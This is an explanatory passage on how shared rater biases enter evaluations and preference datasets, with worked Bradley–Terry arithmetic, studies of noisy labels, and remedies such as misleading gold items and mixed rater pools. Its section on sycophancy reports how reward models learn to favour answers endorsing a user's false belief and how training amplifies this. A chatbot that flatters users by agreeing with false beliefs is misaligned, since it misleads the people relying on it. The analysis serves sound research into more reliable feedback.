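The comparison with people is necessary because a judge may really write better answers than its rivals. But it hides any bias that the judge shares with people. If both overrate a model's long answers by 0.3 points, the human score already includes the 0.3 points, and γ can still be zero. Bias in the human scores can also create a false γ. If people overrate a model's long answers and the model judges them correctly, the model will seem biased against itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues ran a version of the analysis that controls for length but not for other cues, such as a confident tone.

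Human labels work well for exposing biases that people don't have. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested this with pairs of pictures in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. One prompt asked for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch in the background. The correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one showed a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong. Automatic measures and AI judges often preferred the typical but incorrect pictures. The six people who judged a sample of 900 items followed the prompts more closely.

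In that test, a rater could find the mistake just by looking at the picture. Finding a false claim in a fluent paragraph may take a search, and the crowdworkers in 2023 missed most of the factual errors even though they had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google.

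## Preference datasets and the models trained on them

When raters overlook a false claim in an evaluation, one system gets a better score than it deserves. The same oversight in a preference dataset may lead a chatbot to make more such claims, because the developer trains a reward model on the raters' choices and then uses that model to train the chatbot.

### Fitting a reward model

A preference dataset records choices, not scores. The usual way to get scores from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a reward r and assumes that

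P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in JABER. A reward gap of 0 means that raters choose A half the time. A gap of 0.5 means 62%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Run backwards, the formula turns a choice probability p into a gap, ln[p / (1 − p)], which is called the log-odds or logit.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the sum, over all preference pairs, of

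−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer's reward is 1 point higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the sum is smallest when A's reward is about 1 point higher than B's. The sum depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

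Most pairs in a real dataset have only one or a few labels. The reward model is a neural network that computes each reward from the text, so it pools evidence from many pairs. If long answers win more often than their other qualities explain, the network learns to reward length, including in answers that no rater has seen.

### Random flips and a shared tilt

Suppose that each label has a probability q of coming out reversed, whatever the answers are, because raters sometimes click the wrong button. The choice probability then becomes

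q + (1 − 2q)p

which is closer to one half than p was, but on the same side of it as long as q is below one half. With q at 20%:

| True reward gap | Choice probability | After flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |

The gaps shrink but keep their order, and the developer can make up for the lost precision with more labels.

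If the flip rate differs between pairs, the ranking of answers can change. Suppose answer A is 2 points better than C, answer B is 1 point better than C, and raters compare each of them only with C. If 40% of the A–C labels flip and none of the B–C labels do, A appears to be 0.31 points better than C, and B still appears to be 1 point better. B then appears better than A, although most raters chose correctly on both pairs.

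A bias that all raters share is a different kind of error. Suppose an answer is worse than its rival by 0.5 on the logit scale but is longer, and every rater's bias toward length adds 1.0 in its favor. The log-odds of choosing it are −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so each rater prefers the worse answer with probability 0.62. If the raters vote independently on this pair, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding more raters makes the majority more likely to choose the worse answer.

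| Raters | Majority prefers the worse answer | Same, if length earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 5 | 72% | 28% |
| 25 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% |

The reward model learns to score the worse answer 0.5 points higher than the better one. The standard error of that gap is about 0.21 with 100 labels for the pair and about 0.02 with 10,000. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the raters' shared bias.

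Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. If a project replaces every five votes with one majority label, the worse answer wins 72% of the labels instead of 62%, and the fitted gap grows from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Sycophancy as a shared rater error

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts that contain a user's false belief. Sycophancy here means endorsing that belief, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. One answer agrees and another corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues call two such answers a mixed pair.

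Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 70%, 60% and 35% of the time on three equally common mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.41 and −0.62, so the statistic is 0.21.

The main theorem about reward learning assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model, and choice probabilities that some set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce. Under these assumptions, this statistic is positive exactly when the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones. The proof also shows that the statistic equals the difference between those averages. The sum minimized in fitting is smallest when the model reproduces every choice probability. Each reward gap then equals the log-odds for that pair, and the average of the gaps is the statistic. In the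 example, agreeing answers would score 0.21 higher on average.

Counting wins isn't enough to predict this. If raters choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time on four fifths of mixed pairs and 5% of the time on the rest, that answer wins 53% of choices overall. The statistic is still −0.09 because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins.

Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case, which requires the statistic to exceed a margin that depends on the model's average error on mixed pairs. If all real and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the statistic must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. The 0.21 in the example would fall just short.

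The statistic combines the difference in quality between the answers with the raters' tilt toward agreement. If the agreeing answer is worse by 0.5 and the tilt adds 0.3, the statistic is −0.2, so raters still prefer the correction, but by less than they should. A project could isolate the tilt by having raters compare the same two answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

The statistic also doesn't show how many raters favor the agreeing answer. Every rater might choose it with probability 0.62, or 24% might always choose it while the rest choose either answer with equal probability. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, but the whole panel shares the tilt only in the first.

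Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because they find them kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This bias can favour opposite opinions on the same topic, depending on what the user believes, so including equal numbers of prompts from both sides won't cancel it.

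Raters may also prefer whatever matches their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, but they didn't test this. To illustrate what giving the two jobs to different people could achieve, suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time.

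| Share of people with the false belief | Prompt's author judges | Someone else judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% |

Separate raters would help a lot with unusual misconceptions but much less with common ones, which raters are most likely to share.

### What training does to the tilt

The chatbot's training can enlarge a small reward gap. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the starting model.

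Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. This is the gap that would result if raters chose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time.

| β | Agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 97% |

In general, agreement rises if it covaries positively with e^(βr) across the starting model's answers to the prompt. Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift nearly vanishes if the starting model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion. But a model that agrees only 1% of the time would still reach 11% at a β of 5, and 60% at a β of 10.

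A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged, generate N answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, the share of agreeing answers would rise from the starting model's 20% to 59% with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16.

The average reward gap predicts the direction of the shift only when training is weak. Suppose half the answers agree and always get a reward of 1, while the other half make corrections, a tenth of which get 3 and the rest 0. Agreeing answers then have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3. Weak training, with a β of 0.5, raises agreement from 50% to 55%, but strong training, with a β of 2, lowers it to 15% because it heavily favors the few corrections that get 3.

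Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question with a user's opinion attached, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they picked the best of N answers from another model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

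This is reasonable evidence that selecting for reward moves behaviour in the direction of the reward gap. It is much weaker evidence about raters, because nobody measured the bias statistic from human choices. The reward models may have been unable to identify the right answers, and a model that scored at random would still favour agreement on about half the prompts. The two instructions could also have changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so a higher reward for agreeing would be correct.

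### Inconsistent raters

Raters skew a dataset when they lean the same way, but some raters don't even agree with themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels in preference data don't reflect genuine preferences. One person in their data rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and gave one 100 and the other 0, though they differed only in wording.

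Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so their inconsistency was not just independent noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harmful-or-harmless verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

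The raters gave scores from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between two answers. The paper's discussion section describes the procedure as removing only the most inconsistent raters, but the appendix shows that the raters were split at the median, so each group leaves out half of them. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half.

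There were no gold items to show which verdicts were right, and the measure of inconsistency is questionable. It is the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected if the same person's scores had been grouped at random. A theme might contain two prompts, one asking how a drug affects the liver and the other asking how to make the drug. A careful rater might score them 10 and 95. A rater who reacts only to the topic might give both 90, and would count as more consistent. If many raters react to the topic, filtering by this measure could strengthen their shared error.

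Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A panel that always rewards length would pass the same checks. They say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Raters under strain

Raters' shared biases might also vary with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label for long periods under stress, or who read distressing material, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If so, a chatbot trained on their ratings could learn to comfort users in the way those raters preferred.

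The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Most of the public evidence of strain it reviews comes from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot answers.

If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a validating answer by 15 percentage points, the average probability rises by 3 points. A rise from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. The 3-point shift occurs even if the labels are independent. Correlation between raters makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the expected shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. All these values are illustrative.

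The distinction between a shift and a loss of precision matters less to a developer who has only one dataset. If a vendor's whole workforce makes more errors than usual for a month, the effect might average out over many hypothetical datasets, but the developer's reward model still learns from the dataset that contains those errors.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The one most directly about raters is that their preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require records that companies keep private. The planned pilot study would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu, so the pilot could show whether the measures of style work but not whether strain had affected any human rater, as the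 paper makes clear.

### Methods that treat bad labels as noise

Engineers have tended to treat bad labels as scattered mistakes to find and discard. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab to estimate how common such mistakes are. Cleanlab flags labels that look unlikely given a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
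|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% rate for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices between chatbot answers, doesn't mean that 39% of the choices were wrong. The program appears to have checked each answer separately, along with a label for whether it won. When both answers in a pair are good, one still has to lose, and its "lost" label looks like a mistake even if the other answer was better. This may be why the two datasets built from comparisons have by far the highest rates, while the three from which Pan and colleagues took scores for each answer have low ones.

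Their own method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers with similar meanings. It leaves out the labels that fit worst, which make up a set fraction of the data. To test it, they turned the scores in the three less-flagged datasets into yes-or-no labels, flipped 20% of the training labels in the main comparison, and measured how well various methods predicted the unflipped test labels. The table gives the mean squared error for some of these methods, so lower is better.

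| Method | Treatment of suspect labels | HelpSteer | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Trusts every label | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| F-correction | Adjusts for estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Co-Teaching | Two networks choose easily fitted examples for each other | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | Estimates label probabilities item by item | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | Drops labels that clash with those of similar answers | 0.063 | 0.057 |

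All four corrections beat ordinary training, and SelectiveRM had the lowest error. For labels that flip at a set rate, it seems worth using.

None of these methods can be relied on to find a bias that raters share, because they can compare the labels only with other labels and with a model fitted to them. Suppose 1,000 labels concern pairs like the earlier one, in which the worse answer is longer, and about 620 of them favour the worse answer. The other 380 are correct but disagree with the majority, so a filter that removed the worst-fitting 38% would delete them all and leave only labels that favour the worse answer. A method that estimated a flip rate could make the same mistake by treating the 380 as flips.

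Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good labels are more consistent than bad ones, and that this assumption might fail in "adversarial scenarios" where errors resemble a real pattern. Many raters who prefer long answers could produce such errors without any adversary.

Their tests couldn't have revealed a bias shared by the raters either. The label flips they added didn't favour any feature such as length, and the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. If HelpSteer's raters already shared a bias, a method that removed it would have scored worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about checking reward models against held-out human choices, since the check can't detect a bias that is in both sets of labels.

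### What if people simply prefer it?

Someone could object that a preference most raters share isn't an error, because preferences are collected to find out what people want. If people want long, warm, agreeable answers, a reward model that favours such answers is accurate, and a researcher who calls the preference a bias is putting their own taste above everyone else's.

The papers themselves offer some support for this view. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of the procedure that learns from them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to count that as a weak preference and train on it.

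Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the raters were asked to judge. In the example of the user who thinks that muscle turns into fat, raters who were told to choose the more accurate answer made an error if they chose the one that agreed with the user, even if they were the majority. If they were told to choose the answer they liked better, they may have reported their preference accurately, and the developer made the mistake of treating the labels as evidence of accuracy. Many projects ask for the "better" or "more helpful" answer, which leaves it unclear how much accuracy should count. It should probably count for a lot when the question is factual, since the person asking presumably wants to know the answer.

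The objection is much stronger for matters of taste. Suppose two condolence messages are equally truthful, and 62% of raters prefer the warmer one. No reference book could show that those raters are wrong, and the developer has good reason to reward warmth.

Even so, training can turn a mild preference into an extreme one. If the starting model writes warm and plain messages equally often, the reward gap of 0.5 makes 99% of the trained model's messages warm at a β of 10. The 38% of raters who liked the plainer message would hardly ever get one. The problem comes from giving everyone the majority's choice, not from any rater's error.

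In a third kind of case, raters change their minds after checking. None of the four papers had people check an answer's facts and then choose again, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose 62 of 100 raters choose a long answer. When they look up its main claim and find that it is false, 40 of them switch to the other answer. Those 40 seem to have made an error by their own standards, since they wanted a correct answer and thought they had chosen one. The other 22 still prefer the long answer, perhaps because it was friendlier, and the objection holds for them.

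The count of 40 is probably too high, because some people would have switched without checking. The rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 changed scores without learning anything new about it. A control group that chose twice without checking would show how often people switch anyway. If 10 of its 62 members switched, checking would account for only about 30 of the 40 switches. Checking also draws attention to accuracy, which could change what people value as well as what they know. Another group, told to think about accuracy but unable to look anything up, would help separate these two effects.

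Few datasets include a second round like this. The first round alone doesn't show which of the 62 labels are mistakes and which are genuine preferences, so a reward model trained on them learns equally from both to score the long answer higher.

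## Ways to reduce or expose shared error

Once the ratings are in, it is hard to tell whether raters agree because they are right or because they all made the same mistake. Most of the useful work therefore comes earlier, when the project's organizers decide which raters to hire, what to show them and which items to check by other means.

### Mixing the pool

Hiring from more than one group can dilute an error that one group shares. Suppose each rater's errors have a variance of 1, and two raters' errors correlate at 0.4 if they belong to the same group and at 0.1 if they don't. Ten raters from one group have an average with an error variance of

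0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46

Five raters from each of two groups contribute 10 variances of 1, 40 covariances of 0.4 within the groups and 50 covariances of 0.1 between them:

(10 × 1 + 40 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.31

Averaging these ten people's ratings gives a lower variance than averaging any number of ratings from one group, where the variance can't fall below 0.40. But mixing groups doesn't remove the error they all share, so the variance stays above 0.1 however many groups and raters the project adds.

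The second group can help even if it is less skilled. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) compares this to a financial portfolio, where an asset can be worth holding because it does well when the others do badly. If two raters each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.90. Replacing one of them with someone whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's, lowers the variance of the average to 0.63.

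It would be a mistake to conclude that any disagreement is good. The diversity prediction theorem, which *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) uses to explain why crowds can be accurate, holds for every item:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the raters − spread of the ratings around their average

Increasing the spread of ratings can make their average more or less accurate. The long, wrong answer from the start had a true score of 2 and ratings of 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6, so the squared error of the average was 16. Replacing the last rater with someone who gives it a 2 lowers that error to 10.2, while replacing them with someone who gives it a 10 raises it to 23.0. Both changes raise the spread from 0.4 to 2.96. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) drew many small groups at random from the estimates in real experiments and found no significant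 correlation between a group's diversity and its error.

A pool of raters that looks varied may also share errors. If a long, fluent answer fools young and old raters equally, errors correlate at 0.4 between the age groups as well as within them, and the variance is back at 0.46. One age group may be harsher on average, but this offset doesn't affect the correlation.

How much demographics matter depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that gender, race, age and politics influence ratings mainly on socially charged questions and don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging sentiment or word similarity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a strong demographic signal in ratings of toxic comments and a weak one in ratings of chatbot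 safety, although agreement among raters was about equally low in both (alphas of 0.27 and 0.24).

These results concern differences in ratings, not in errors, so they are only a rough guide. There may be other good reasons to want a representative pool, but a project that wants less correlated errors should probably choose groups by how they would do the task, for instance people who look up claims and people who read for a general impression. It can then use gold items to check whether errors are less correlated between the groups than within them.

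### Gold items with a misleading cue

Gold items can expose even errors that all raters share, but only if the shared habit leads to wrong answers on those items. Suppose a project has 100 gold pairs, and the longer answer is correct in 80 of them. A rater who always picks the longer answer scores 80% and would pass many quality checks, despite scoring zero on the other 20 pairs.

A better gold set separates length from correctness. For each question, a writer can prepare a correct answer and a wrong one, each in a short version and a long version that adds no new claims. Someone then checks all four against references. Half of the gold pairs contain a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and the other half contain a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

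A rater who guesses gets about 50% right whether the longer or the shorter answer is correct, so the gap between the two scores is near zero. A skilled rater who favors longer answers might get 95% right when the longer answer is correct and 65% when the shorter one is. With 50 pairs of each kind, that 30-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. If most raters show such a gap and fail on the same pairs, they have a shared item error. The picture test with the cockroach used the same principle, since the correct picture showed the less typical animal.

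A check set made of items on which people already agree is easy to build but works badly for finding shared errors. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used such a set for a different purpose, to test whether crowdworkers understood a labelling task. For one dataset, they used four check items on which 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed. Some workers then saw an AI model's suggested labels, which changed their own labels a great deal, as described below. But the failure rate on the check items, 11.6% overall, didn't change significantly.

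Misleading gold items require expert time, and they reveal only the cues that somebody suspected. They also have to look like ordinary items, or raters will take special care over them. A project needs to check a random sample of its ordinary items to find cues nobody has thought of.

### Order, length and separate questions

A project should give each rater the items in a different order to spread out the effects of fatigue. If raters compare pairs of answers, it should also randomise which answer appears on the left. If raters choose the left-hand answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, a system that always appears on the left will win 60% of those comparisons. Swapping sides at random brings its share back to 50%. Jha advises always balancing the order. His evidence comes from AI judges rather than people, but the precaution takes so little effort that it hardly needs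 more support.

Controlling length removes the part of the shared item error that comes from length. A developer can ask both systems for answers of about 150 words, but this changes what the ratings measure, because a system that normally writes 400 words may do better or worse when held to 150. The developer can instead compare only answers of similar length, as the emoji study did, but this discards data. Neither method removes error that comes from a confident tone.

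Separate questions address a different problem, which is that raters can weigh the same qualities differently. If a project asks only for an overall score, two experts may agree about a painting's technique and mood but disagree about the total because one gives more weight to technique and the other to mood. Zhao and colleagues gave this as a reason for asking about five qualities of each painting. A narrow question, such as how many statements are false, can also have a clearer true score.

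Thorndike's army officers answered separate questions, and their ratings still showed the halo effect. Asking about accuracy and style in separate sittings, or asking different people, should make a rater's impression of the style less likely to affect their accuracy score. It won't help if a confident tone keeps every rater from noticing the false statements. Each extra sitting requires reading the answer again, which can nearly double the cost.

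### Pairs or single scores

The painting study is unusually useful because the same people rated the same items both singly and in pairs. The five experts on each panel first scored its 50 paintings one at a time on all five qualities. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings two at a time, choosing a winner or a tie on each quality. Each panel judged 612 of its 1,225 possible pairs. Across the panels, this produced 45,900 pairwise judgments, compared with 3,750 single scores.

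| Measure | Single scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agree | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Expert-hours | about 7 | about 108 |

Kendall's W measures how alike several people's rankings are, from 0 to 1. It was higher for pairs than for single scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Zhao and colleagues calculated it for single scores by turning each expert's scores into the choices they implied, so a painting scored 4 beat one scored 3.

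The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The single scores always came first, so the experts knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Each painting also appeared in about 24 pairs but got only one score per quality from each expert, so individual mistakes affect the rankings from pairs less. The extra data doesn't explain the gap in kappa, because kappa compares individual choices.

Comparing pairs also took much longer than giving single scores. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.621 with single scores and 0.739 with pairs. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, about nine experts per panel giving single scores would produce as reliable a ranking as five comparing pairs. At the study's pace, that would take about 13 hours instead of 108. The calculation assumes that a project can find more experts like the first ones, which may be difficult.

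Pairwise comparison removes rater offsets because each rater judges both items, just as an offset cancels when one rater scores two systems. Slope errors don't normally change the choice either, but an error that all raters make about the same item can. Suppose a short, correct answer deserves a 5 and a long, wrong one deserves a 2 but looks like a 6 to everyone. Raters will prefer the long answer whether they score the two separately or compare them side by side.

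The study measured agreement rather than accuracy. One of its tests used paintings grouped into high, medium and low quality. Rankings from pairs put paintings from the three levels in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for single scores. But experts set the levels through discussion, so a taste they all shared would have shaped the levels as well as the rankings.

### Suggestions from a model

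Many projects now show raters a model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. The same suggestion then influences every rater of an item and could lead them to make the same error.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that was labelled correct or incorrect "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and they took the right answers from expert labels. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion and so were in effect gold items with a misleading cue.

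| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |

Each rate rests on very few tables. If five people judge independently at these rates, the majority will catch a misspelled number about 96% of the time, but it will accept the figure that breaks the rules about 82% of the time, up from 69% for one person.

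Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% without the requirement).

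Attitudes to AI made more difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Only 1,230 of the participants took the attitude survey, but the result is still a reason to include sceptics in a mixed pool and to be wary of having AI enthusiasts check an AI's work.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. People might have misread the rules anyway. Schroeder and colleagues included such a group. Their crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations about vaccines and health in New York, with five people per quote. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

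| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the crowd's labels count as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |

(The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses labels and when it adds wrong ones. The 0.79 comes from the version that listed the suggestions as text.)

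GPT-4 produced the same labels in both cases, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the human labels. The number of quotes assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident but didn't save time, although they had an extra question to answer.

The labels did not necessarily get worse, since the themes were open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have found some that people had missed. But a project that uses such labels to test GPT-4 is partly comparing GPT-4 with its own output, and high agreement among the raters does not show that their labels are independent of GPT-4.

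A simple remedy is to show raters the model's suggestion only after they have given a first answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this and found that the model sometimes caught labels that people had overlooked. A project that saves both answers can use the first to measure how well the model does and the second to find omissions. However, raters must make a second decision on each item, which takes up some of the time the suggestions were meant to save.

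### Training and guidelines

Good guidelines define what the true score should measure and reduce errors caused by confusion, but they can also lead raters to make the same mistake. Suppose a guideline calls for rewarding thorough answers, and most raters judge thoroughness by length. Suppose also that the variance of the true scores and the variance of each rater's errors both stay at 1, but training raises the shared part of the error variance from 0.2 to 0.6.

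| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Validity of one rater | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Validity of a very large panel's average | 0.91 | 0.79 |

After the training, the raters agree more and each is as accurate as before, but the panel as a whole is less accurate. A manager who judged the training by agreement would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

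*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in images. Raters who followed the same convention agreed more, while opposing "schools of thought" of similar size reduced agreement even when there were more raters. The simulations measured consensus, so a shared convention would have raised it even if the convention was wrong. Common guidance can still be worthwhile. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* describes how a shared aid makes people more accurate but less diverse, and either effect can outweigh the other.

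The emissions experiment suggests that a short tutorial may achieve little. Participants all read three screens of instructions and saw two worked examples, and the rules stayed at the bottom of every screen. Most still accepted the figure that broke the rules. Time spent on the instructions was essentially unrelated to accuracy. However, the experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the tutorial didn't help at all or just didn't help enough.

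A project can test whether rater training works by training a random half of its raters and giving both halves the same gold items, including misleading ones. Training that works should raise accuracy on those items as well as agreement.

### Publishing each rater's labels

Releasing every rater's labels lets other people look for errors, though it doesn't remove any. Readers can see whether one person decided the result, as happened in the emoji study, or whether two groups of raters lean in different directions. They can't detect a mistake that all the raters share from the labels alone, but if someone later checks 50 of the items against references, the individual labels will show who got them wrong.

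Datasets in which different groups rated the same pairs are scarce. Jha looked for some, and two of the four he tried were unsuitable. HelpSteer2 gave combined scores without rater identities. In PRISM, each participant rated their own conversation, so no two people rated the same item, and publishing more labels wouldn't have helped.

A useful data release gives each rater a code that stays the same across items. It also records the rater's group, the order in which they saw the items and whether they saw any suggestions. Beck and colleagues randomised the order of their tables, but their software didn't save it, so they couldn't study its effect. The main drawback is that a rater's answers and background together may be enough to identify them.

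### Dividing the budget

With a fixed budget, using more raters per item means rating fewer items. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a 2024 contest for systems that answer questions with citations. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, but the organisers had people check only the first so that they could cover more topics.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), from Google, summarises simulations from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). Extra items usually help more than extra raters when measuring how well a model matches the majority label. Extra raters help more when the aim is to capture the range of opinion, which often takes more than ten raters per item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings can be enough.

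Those simulations drew new raters for each item, which assumes that raters' habits don't carry over from one item to the next. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled whole batches of items together with the people who had rated them. They compared a model that copied the raters' behaviour with one that had 30% of its responses randomly altered, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. For ratings of toxic comments, keeping track of raters increased that number from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures and at least doubled it on the others.

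This research examines whether another team would get the same result, not whether the result is right. The raters' labels define the correct answer, so if the raters all prefer long, wrong answers, the simulated raters do too. The standard planning method, the "D-study", has the same limitation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* teaches it as a way to choose the numbers of items and raters, but it would treat an error that all raters make on an item as a property of the item.

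Of the three purchases, only independent checks can measure such an error. Suppose a developer wants to know the average quality gap between two systems and has 1,000 units to spend. One person's rating of the gap on one prompt costs 1 unit, and an expert check, assumed to be correct, costs 10. The real gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The raters all share a bias, and their errors vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5.

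The developer can estimate the bias by checking a random 50 of the rated prompts and averaging the differences between the ratings and the checks, and can then subtract that bias. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the final answer.

| Purchase | Shared bias of 0.3 | No shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ratings | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 500 ratings and 50 checks | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 checks | 0.10 | 0.10 |

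With these numbers, the checks double the typical error if the raters have no shared bias, but cut it by almost three quarters if the bias is 0.3 points. They reduce the error whenever the bias exceeds about 0.07 points. A developer who doesn't know how large the bias is could start with a small batch of checks and use the result to decide how to spend the rest of the budget.
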